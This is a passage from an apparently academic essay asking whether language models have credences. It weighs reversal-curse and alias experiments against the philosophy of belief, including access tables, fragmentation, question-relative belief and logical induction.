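For example, if a text mentions Joe Biden ten times, and the region around the average contains eight of those mentions and two of Barack Obama, both measures are 0.8. Sakata and colleagues combined the measures into one score and summarised it over different levels of difficulty. The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 where one name could stand for several things, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state, and 0.66 to 0.8 where one thing had several names. Both results were well above those for fixed word vectors, which represent only the words of the name.

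One measure of how much a thing's names vary is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name. "Obama" needs seven added characters, including the space, to become "Barack Obama", which gives 7 ÷ 12, or about 0.58. All of the models did noticeably worse when the average for a thing was above 0.8. For example, Llama-2 with 7 billion weights scored only 0.5 on the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. RedirectQA shows a similar pattern in answers, with different spellings of a name causing less trouble than unrelated names.

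These clusters are good evidence that a model doesn't treat every name as an isolated string, but weaker evidence that it has learned which names corefer. Each name appeared inside a sentence, and sentences about one basketball team tend to have similar subject matter. The surrounding words could therefore bring the vectors for Saski Baskonia and Taugrés together even if the model had never learned that they are one team. A question such as "What is Jack Back's occupation?" provides no such context. Sakata and colleagues also compressed the vectors with a method that finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. This can reveal information in a network, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information to answer questions.

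The clusters were clearest in the early layers. In the same Llama-2 model, the score for varied names rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then declined. Sakata and colleagues suggest that later layers may lose some of the information because they prepare to predict the next word. That fits Wang and Sun's view that a network represents a thing differently when it reads the name than when it is about to produce it.

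### Names in other languages

A name in another language or script is also an alias, and again a model can fail because it doesn't know the identity, because it doesn't use it, or because the question has changed. Gopal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B in Marathi, keeping the question and the people the same and changing only the script. The model affirmed 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. A second test in Malayalam, which uses another script and belongs to another language family, gave 5.3% for the native script. The scores also separated true pairs from false ones somewhat less well in Devanagari, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the whole difference.

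Comparisons of factual recall across languages often change the grammar along with the name. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, studied a widely used test that inserts translated names into fixed sentence templates. In Russian, this can produce a masculine verb for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. They replaced the templates with whole sentences from Google Translate and tested Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. The share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian and from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech, but didn't improve in Croatian. Bad grammar in the prompts therefore caused some of the apparent failures to transfer facts between languages.

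Recall can also fall when the question uses the thing's ordinary name. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,742 facts in five languages, first with direct questions and then with short scenarios. In one scenario, a person on a business trip to a named country has to fill in official forms, and the model must give the language to use. The models generally recalled fewer facts with the scenarios than with direct questions. An unfamiliar alias can't explain the drop, because the scenario names the country. The drop was smaller in the larger Llama and Gemma models. Giving the traveller a common real name instead of an invented one made no consistent difference.

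## Must a degree of belief be the same under every wording?

Premise 1 is that a credence in a proposition should be the same for every sentence that the model understands as expressing that proposition. "Should" has two readings. The premise may state a rule for credences, so that a thinker who breaks it has credences but is irrational. Or it may state part of what it takes to have credences, so that a system whose probabilities vary enough with the wording has no credences. The argument needs the second, stronger reading because it concludes that the model's probabilities aren't credences in propositions.

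### The case for one credence per proposition

In probability theory, a rational person is never surer of a claim than of anything it entails, so if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). An identity and its reversal entail each other, so they must have the same probability.

Hofweber and colleagues use the philosopher James Joyce's 1998 argument to explain why a thinker should obey such laws. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the credence in each proposition and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score is better. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and 0.1 in the reversed sentence. The two sentences are either both true or both false.

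| Credences in the two sentences | Score if both are true | Score if both are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Replacing two unequal credences a and b with their average always lowers the score by (a − b)² ÷ 2. The person could make this improvement without learning anything about the composer. Joyce proved more generally that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the world is like.

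This argument applies only to a thinker that aims at accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues therefore hold that the rules of rationality don't apply to a model trained purely to predict text, but do apply to one that has also been fine-tuned for truthfulness, for example by rewarding true answers. By this test, the premise does not apply to GPT-3 or Llama-1 as Berglund and colleagues used them, since their training had only taught them to predict text. It would apply to GPT-4 and to the chat models that Lin and colleagues tested if their fine-tuning rewarded true answers.

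Hofweber and colleagues add that inconsistent answers from a truth-tuned model may be hard to interpret. The model may be failing to meet the demand for coherence, or it may be meeting the earlier demand to imitate its training text, which contradicts itself. Imitation is a weaker explanation for the reversal curse. Text that contains "A is B" but never "B is A" isn't inconsistent, so imitating it faithfully would give a model no reason to doubt the reverse.

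They also treat coherence as a rule for credences, not as part of the definition of a credence. On their account, a model can assent to "not p" more or less strongly than it dissents from p and still have credences in both, although this would count against its rationality. By the same reasoning, different numbers for two wordings of one proposition would show only that the model is irrational. But it would then be unclear which number is the credence, a problem that doesn't arise for a proposition and its negation because each can have its own number.

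### Standards for a belief-like state

The stronger reading of premise 1 has defenders too. Donald Davidson and David Lewis, two of the most influential philosophers of mind in the last century, thought that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs unless those beliefs largely fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply a graded version of this idea to the inside of a language model. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses in deciding what to write. Researchers usually search for such a tag with a probe, a separate program that reads the model's internal vectors. Herrmann and Levinstein count a tag as more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

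- *Accuracy*: the tag is mostly right about matters where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the tags obey logic and probability theory closely enough, cover combinations of sentences such as "p and q", and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading the tag works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
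- *Use*: the tag affects the model's output in the way a belief would, so that changing it from true to false changes what the model writes.

One of their examples of rephrasing is close to the Tom Cruise case. They want the same credence for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because the two sentences describe the same state of affairs. The second sentence uses the converse relation, just as "child of" is the converse of "mother of". Their standard therefore covers reversals whether or not the sentence is strictly an identity statement.

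The experiments in earlier sections weren't designed around these standards, but some of the results bear on them.

| Standard | Reversed sentences | Coreferring names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High for recall in the trained direction, near zero in the other | Lower under many aliases, though partly because the model doesn't know whom they name |
| Coherence | Fails if recall is the measure; unknown for complete sentences | Can fail only where the model knows that the names corefer, which existing tests rarely establish |
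| Uniformity | Not tested, since the standard concerns subjects, not word order | Not tested |
| Use | Edits to one direction hardly affect the other | Edits made under one name often affect answers under an existing alias |

The entries under coherence are the least certain, because none of the reversal experiments applied a truth probe to complete sentences. A better test would be to train such a probe on ordinary facts, fine-tune the model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and apply the probe to that sentence, its reverse, and versions with the wrong director. If the probe separated the right director from the wrong ones equally well in both orders, the model would meet the coherence standard on facts it can't recall in reverse.

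Even so, a flaw in the probe could cause a failure on that test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect truth. The probes were over 80% accurate on simple facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had presumably learned a feature that correlated with truth in their training examples, and such a feature might also depend on word order.

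Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracks the truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense but lacks a single representation of belief. They also do not think that training on prediction rules out beliefs. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so is useful. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that states that serve only prediction are not beliefs, however accurate they are.

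### Having information without being able to use it

In 1978 the philosopher Lawrence Powers described someone who knows the word "deny" but fails to answer when asked for a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y. Hearing the answer doesn't teach them a new fact about spelling, since they could already spell "deny". If a credence had to be the same in every situation where it matters, we would have to say that this person both was and wasn't sure that "deny" ends in E-N-Y.

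Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain such cases by distinguishing the information a person has from the conditions under which it is immediately accessible. They compare an ordinary telephone book with a reverse telephone book, which lists the same entries sorted by number. The reverse book contains no extra information, but computer hackers in the early 1980s prized it because it let them look up who had a given number.

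Elga and Rayo give an example from human memory that closely resembles the reversal curse. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't say. If we describe Jack simply as believing that Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we describe him as not believing it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that any adequate description of Jack's mind must specify what information he can use under which conditions.

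They do this with an *access table*. Each row gives a condition and the information available under it. An access table for the Hawthorne fact might look like this for LLaMA2-13B, which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on sentences with the description first:

| Condition | Information accessible about the fact |
|---|---|
| Asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", with no options | Uriah Hawthorne composed it |
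| Asked the same question with four names to choose from | None (it chose Leona Hargrove) |
| Asked what Uriah Hawthorne is known for | Little or none |
| Shown the fact in the prompt, then asked about it in either direction | Uriah Hawthorne composed it |

The third row is based on the group's low scores on such questions, and the fourth on other models' success at reversing facts given in their prompts. A fuller version would put a whole credence function in each row instead of a fact. The model's credence that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" might be 0.95 in the first row and 0.25 in the second, and the credences within each row could still obey the laws of probability. A system described this way violates premise 1, but its numbers are still credences in propositions.

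Elga and Rayo argue against the view that Jack has no belief about 23-H until the right question gives him one. They ask what about Jack, before the question, explains why he answers so quickly. If nothing does, his memories are not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If his memories explain it, a description of them must include which questions bring them back, so it is in effect an access table. They think the guises discussed earlier also amount to access tables, because pairing a proposition with a guise in effect pairs it with a condition of access.

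An access table doesn't specify how a mind or machine works inside. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of aliens with very different brains, two of whom could still have the same information available under the same condition. They also borrow a comparison with book buyers, who may want fast delivery but don't care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints them on demand. So an access table can describe a language model even though *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found separate vectors for the two directions of a fact. For the same reason, we can't use an access table to decide which hypothesis about storage is right. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes accounts like Elga and Rayo's, which divide a thinker's state into several, from an approach that explains limited access by how a thinker processes its representations. Either description fits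 GPT-5 when it narrows its gap between forward and reverse questions by writing out intermediate steps.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, thinks the picture of separate fragments is too crude. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves can usually combine two or three relevant facts about the position but not seven or eight, and a division into fragments doesn't explain why. He suggests thinking about retrieval from a store that keeps information in many formats and may be poorly indexed. The chess objection has little force for a fact as simple as Hawthorne's, because there is only one item to retrieve, but the idea of a poor index fits well.

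Schwarz also describes a failure that is more like the one with coreferring names than the reversal curse. Someone in a T-shirt may say that they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, although they are sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. They don't know a convention about words. A model that has never connected Jack Back with David Guetta is in a similar position, and premise 1 already exempts it. The chess player and Jack need a different exemption, because they lack access to something they know.

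### Beliefs that are neither present nor absent

Does a model believe the Hawthorne fact if the fact is accessible in only some rows of its access table? Elga and Rayo reject the simple rule that a believer needs access under at least one condition. They prefer Eric Schwitzgebel's idea that believing something is having most of the dispositions that ordinary people would associate with that belief. Someone with only some of them is in an in-between state. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, who argues sincerely that intelligence doesn't differ between races but consistently underrates Black people in her spontaneous judgments about individuals, so we can't predict what she will do just by saying that she believes it or that she doesn't.

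In-between belief differs from a credence of 0.5. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but confidently helps an artist draw a fat man without a beard. If we said she was unsure about the beard, we would expect her to hesitate, but she never does. A second witness might do the reverse, picking beardless men from line-ups and describing a bearded one to the artist. "Confused about the beard" describes both witnesses equally well, although they behave in opposite ways.

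Models trained on facts in opposite orders resemble these two witnesses. One can supply Barrington's description but not her name, and the other can supply Hawthorne's name but not his description. Averaging each model's forward and reverse scores into a medium degree of belief would hide this difference and predict hesitation in both directions. Each model seems to have some of the dispositions involved in believing its fact and to lack others.

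### Beliefs as answers to questions

Access tables don't specify which conditions matter. Seth Yalcin's account is more specific, because it makes belief relative to questions. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" groups worlds by the piece's composer, while "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" groups them by his list of works. The proposition that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" is one group under the first question but covers many groups under the second, since he might have written other things. On Yalcin's account, a person can believe the proposition as an answer to one question without believing it as an answer to the other.

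This account makes clearer predictions than access tables. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer, because the question still divides the worlds in the same way, but reversing it changes the division and so may change the answer. GPT-3 roughly fit these predictions. It answered new phrasings of the forward question but not the reverse one. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that direction mattered and wording didn't.

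The account fits other results less well. If "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" pick out the same man in every possible world, then "What does David Guetta do for a living?" and "What does Jack Back do for a living?" are the same question, and the account can't explain why a model would treat them differently unless the model doesn't know that the names corefer. The multiple-choice results are a problem for stricter versions of the account, which add that someone who can answer a question can also answer any narrower question it settles. "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" settles "Which of these four people composed it?", but the fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B answered the first correctly and the second incorrectly. Critics have argued that such principles are implausible for people too, so a defender could drop them, but the account would then predict less.

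### How well people recall things in reverse

Jack is an invented character, so his case shows only that we can make sense of a one-way memory, not that people often have one. Tests of short-term memory give some evidence on this, since adults can typically repeat six or seven digits in the order they heard them and about five in reverse. The difference is modest, though, and digits held in short-term memory are less like fine-tuned facts than like facts in a model's prompt, which models reverse almost perfectly.

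Experiments on paired associates are a closer parallel. Participants study pairs of words, such as "table" and "river", then see one word and have to produce the other. In 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that the association is equally strong in both directions. On their view, people do worse in reverse mainly because they have had less practice at producing the first word of each pair, so the difference should largely disappear when both words are equally easy to produce. This effect of practice resembles the prediction bias in language models. But GPT-3 had had equal practice at producing all the names in Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test, and it still didn't favour the right one.

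The psychologist Michael Kahana pointed out in 2002 that people could score equally in both directions even if each direction used a separate link. Suppose people recall half of their pairs forwards and half in reverse. If the two links are independent, they should recall about a quarter of the pairs both ways. If both directions depend on one association, they should recall nearly half of the pairs both ways and most of the others in neither direction. The experimental results were much closer to the second pattern. In 2001, Daniel Rizzuto and Kahana had found that a neural network model matched human results best when its forward and backward links were highly correlated in strength. They concluded that people blend two associated ideas into a single unit.

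A similar calculation would help for GPT-5, which correctly answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. If success in the two directions were independent, it would answer both questions correctly for about 61% of the facts (0.829 × 0.74). If it used one state to answer both, the figure could be as high as 74%. Some facts are easier in both directions, which would also raise the figure, so the comparison would have to use facts of similar difficulty.

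The gap in fine-tuned models is larger than any in the paired-associate experiments. On description-first facts, GPT-3 scored 96.7% forwards and 0.1% in reverse. Text learned by heart is a closer human parallel. Many people can immediately give the next line of a song but have to sing from the beginning to find the previous one. We usually say that they have memorised a sequence, not that they believe the second line follows the first but doubt that the first precedes the second.

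Human memory is therefore a reason to weaken premise 1 to allow modest gaps, since people have such gaps in their ordinary beliefs. It gives less support to the claim that someone can believe a fact while failing almost completely in one direction. A defender of GPT-3 could say that it learns facts as people learn songs. But people can usually work out the reverse fact by going through the song in their heads, and Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 without giving it a chance to do anything similar.

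### Credences in sentences

All these accounts keep propositions as what people believe and add conditions, dispositions or questions. Another option is to assign credences to sentences, so that two wordings of one proposition can have different credences without contradiction. Philosophers had reasons to consider this option before language models existed. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. The solution is on a note within Watson's reach, so he should obviously look at it. But standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it implies that Watson is already certain of the solution and has nothing to gain from the note.

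Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) loosened this requirement, so that a person must give full credence to truths they know but not to every truth that logic guarantees. Haim Gaifman later developed probabilities that need to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences. Dropping coherence altogether would go too far, because nothing would then prevent someone from being surer that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. It is tempting to require credences to respect only the obvious entailments, but Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work if a thinker has a single credence function q. Suppose that each sentence in a list obviously entails the next. Respecting every step means that

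q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however long the list is and however far from obvious it is that the first sentence entails the last. A long proof is a list of this sort.

They give a thinker several credence functions, one for each condition, and require coherence only among the sentences the thinker is attending to in that condition. This suggests a weaker form of premise 1, on which two wordings must have the same credence whenever the thinker has both in mind. The person who can't think of "deny" doesn't break this rule, and neither does a model that fails to recall a name. A model would break it by giving clearly different answers when one prompt asks both whether Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and whether the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Hawthorne. None of the reversal experiments measured this.

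Elga and Rayo also describe how inference works. In their example, Watson considers a bet on a long, contradictory sentence. As he works out each part, he adds what he learns to every row of his access table, until his credence in the sentence is 0 in every row. A person who has once thought of "deny" in this way will probably remember it tomorrow. A language model can do the same within a conversation, but as Herrmann and Levinstein note, it starts each new conversation in the same state. It loses whatever it worked out about Hawthorne unless someone puts that information in a prompt or trains the model on it.

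*Logical induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives credences to sentences but still pushes equivalent sentences towards the same credence. An algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a mathematical language and revises the prices as another process proves more theorems. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. The prices are acceptable if no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. If "a = b" and "b = a" kept different prices, a trader could make a sure profit on every pair of shares, as in the earlier example of the two bets. So the prices of sentences that are easy to prove equivalent must converge, although they may start out different.

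Next-token training has nothing equivalent to that trader, so a model can keep assigning inconsistent probabilities to a sentence and its reverse without being penalized. Its probabilities are like those at an early stage of logical induction, except that nothing in the training data forces them to improve.

### Sentences in the head and on the page

Philosophers who say that belief is a relation to a sentence usually mean a sentence in the mind. Jerry Fodor held that someone who believes it is raining has a mental sentence with that meaning, in an inner code, which plays a certain part in their reasoning. Hartry Field divided belief into a relation between a person and an inner sentence, and a relation between that sentence and what it means. On this view, a bilingual person who hears "It is raining" and "Il pleut" may store one mental sentence for both. Their credence would then be the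 same whichever language someone used to ask.

The conclusion of the argument from the failures, that a model's probabilities "attach to sentences", could refer to public strings or to mental sentences. Public strings are the particular words on the page, which is the sense of "string" in string-bound storage. Probabilities attached to them would change with every rephrasing, and GPT-3's success with new phrasings counts against this. Probabilities attached to something like mental sentences could stay the same under rephrasing and still change when a fact is reversed, if "a is b" and "b is a" were two different mental sentences.

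But a one-way link is probably not a mental sentence in Fodor's sense. He believed in an inner code partly because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, since both thoughts have the same parts in different places. An inner sentence about Hawthorne would have one part that stands for Hawthorne and another that stands for his symphony, and a process that could find either part should be able to use it to find the whole sentence. Wang and Sun's experiments suggest that ordinary language models represent a person differently when the person is the subject of a question than when the person is the answer. If so, such a model has no single part for Hawthorne that would appear in both thoughts, and its store of facts is less like a set of inner sentences than like a telephone book, which is easy to search by name but not by number. This is not a problem for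 Elga and Rayo, because on their view, saying that someone has a credence of 1/3 doesn't imply that a sentence in the person's head is labeled "1/3".

### Would a lookup table have beliefs?

An account that lets credences change from one condition to the next can be made to fit almost anything. A program could store a reply to each question on a list, answering "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies" and "a film director" when asked what Hawthorne does. An access table that treats each question as a separate condition would describe this program perfectly and make it seem to be a fragmented believer, though it would be odd to say that it believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about a dictionary, which carries information about the world without knowing any of it.

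Elga and Rayo accept that very finely divided conditions would turn an access table into "a mere listing of overly specific dispositions", so they require the conditions to be broad enough for the table to describe behaviour systematically. Their later paper also requires coherence within each condition and inferences that spread from one condition to others. They also say that an access table predicts behaviour only for agents that use their information to further their goals, which is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. Together these requirements exclude the list of questions. Language models meet only some of the requirements.

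| Requirement | A list of questions and answers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A few broad conditions predict many answers | No, since each question needs its own row | Mostly, for new phrasings of a forward question; less so when options are added |
| Credences cohere within a condition | Only by luck | Not measured for two wordings in one prompt |
| A change in one place spreads to others | No | To paraphrases and some aliases; hardly at all to reverse questions, unless the fact is in the prompt |
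| The information serves different tasks | No | Yes, for implanted facts such as the baking temperature |

The third requirement is the hardest to satisfy by accident, because it concerns how the system would change if it learned something new. When someone corrects a person's belief about who composed a piece, the person's answers to related questions change too. Someone who corrected one line of the list would have to correct every other relevant line by hand. Editing a fact in a language model is much like correcting the list, because each direction of the fact needs its own edit.

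A large enough list could still imitate a believer in every conversation, as the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 with an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say within a fixed time. GPT-3 can't be such a machine, because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens and it has only 175 billion weights, so it has to treat many prompts alike. But Block's machine would have a tidy access table with broad conditions, and its credences under each condition could be coherent. To avoid counting it as a believer, Elga and Rayo would have to set a condition on its internal workings, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, and so give up their neutrality about architecture. How a network stores the two directions of a fact would then matter again to whether it believes the fact.
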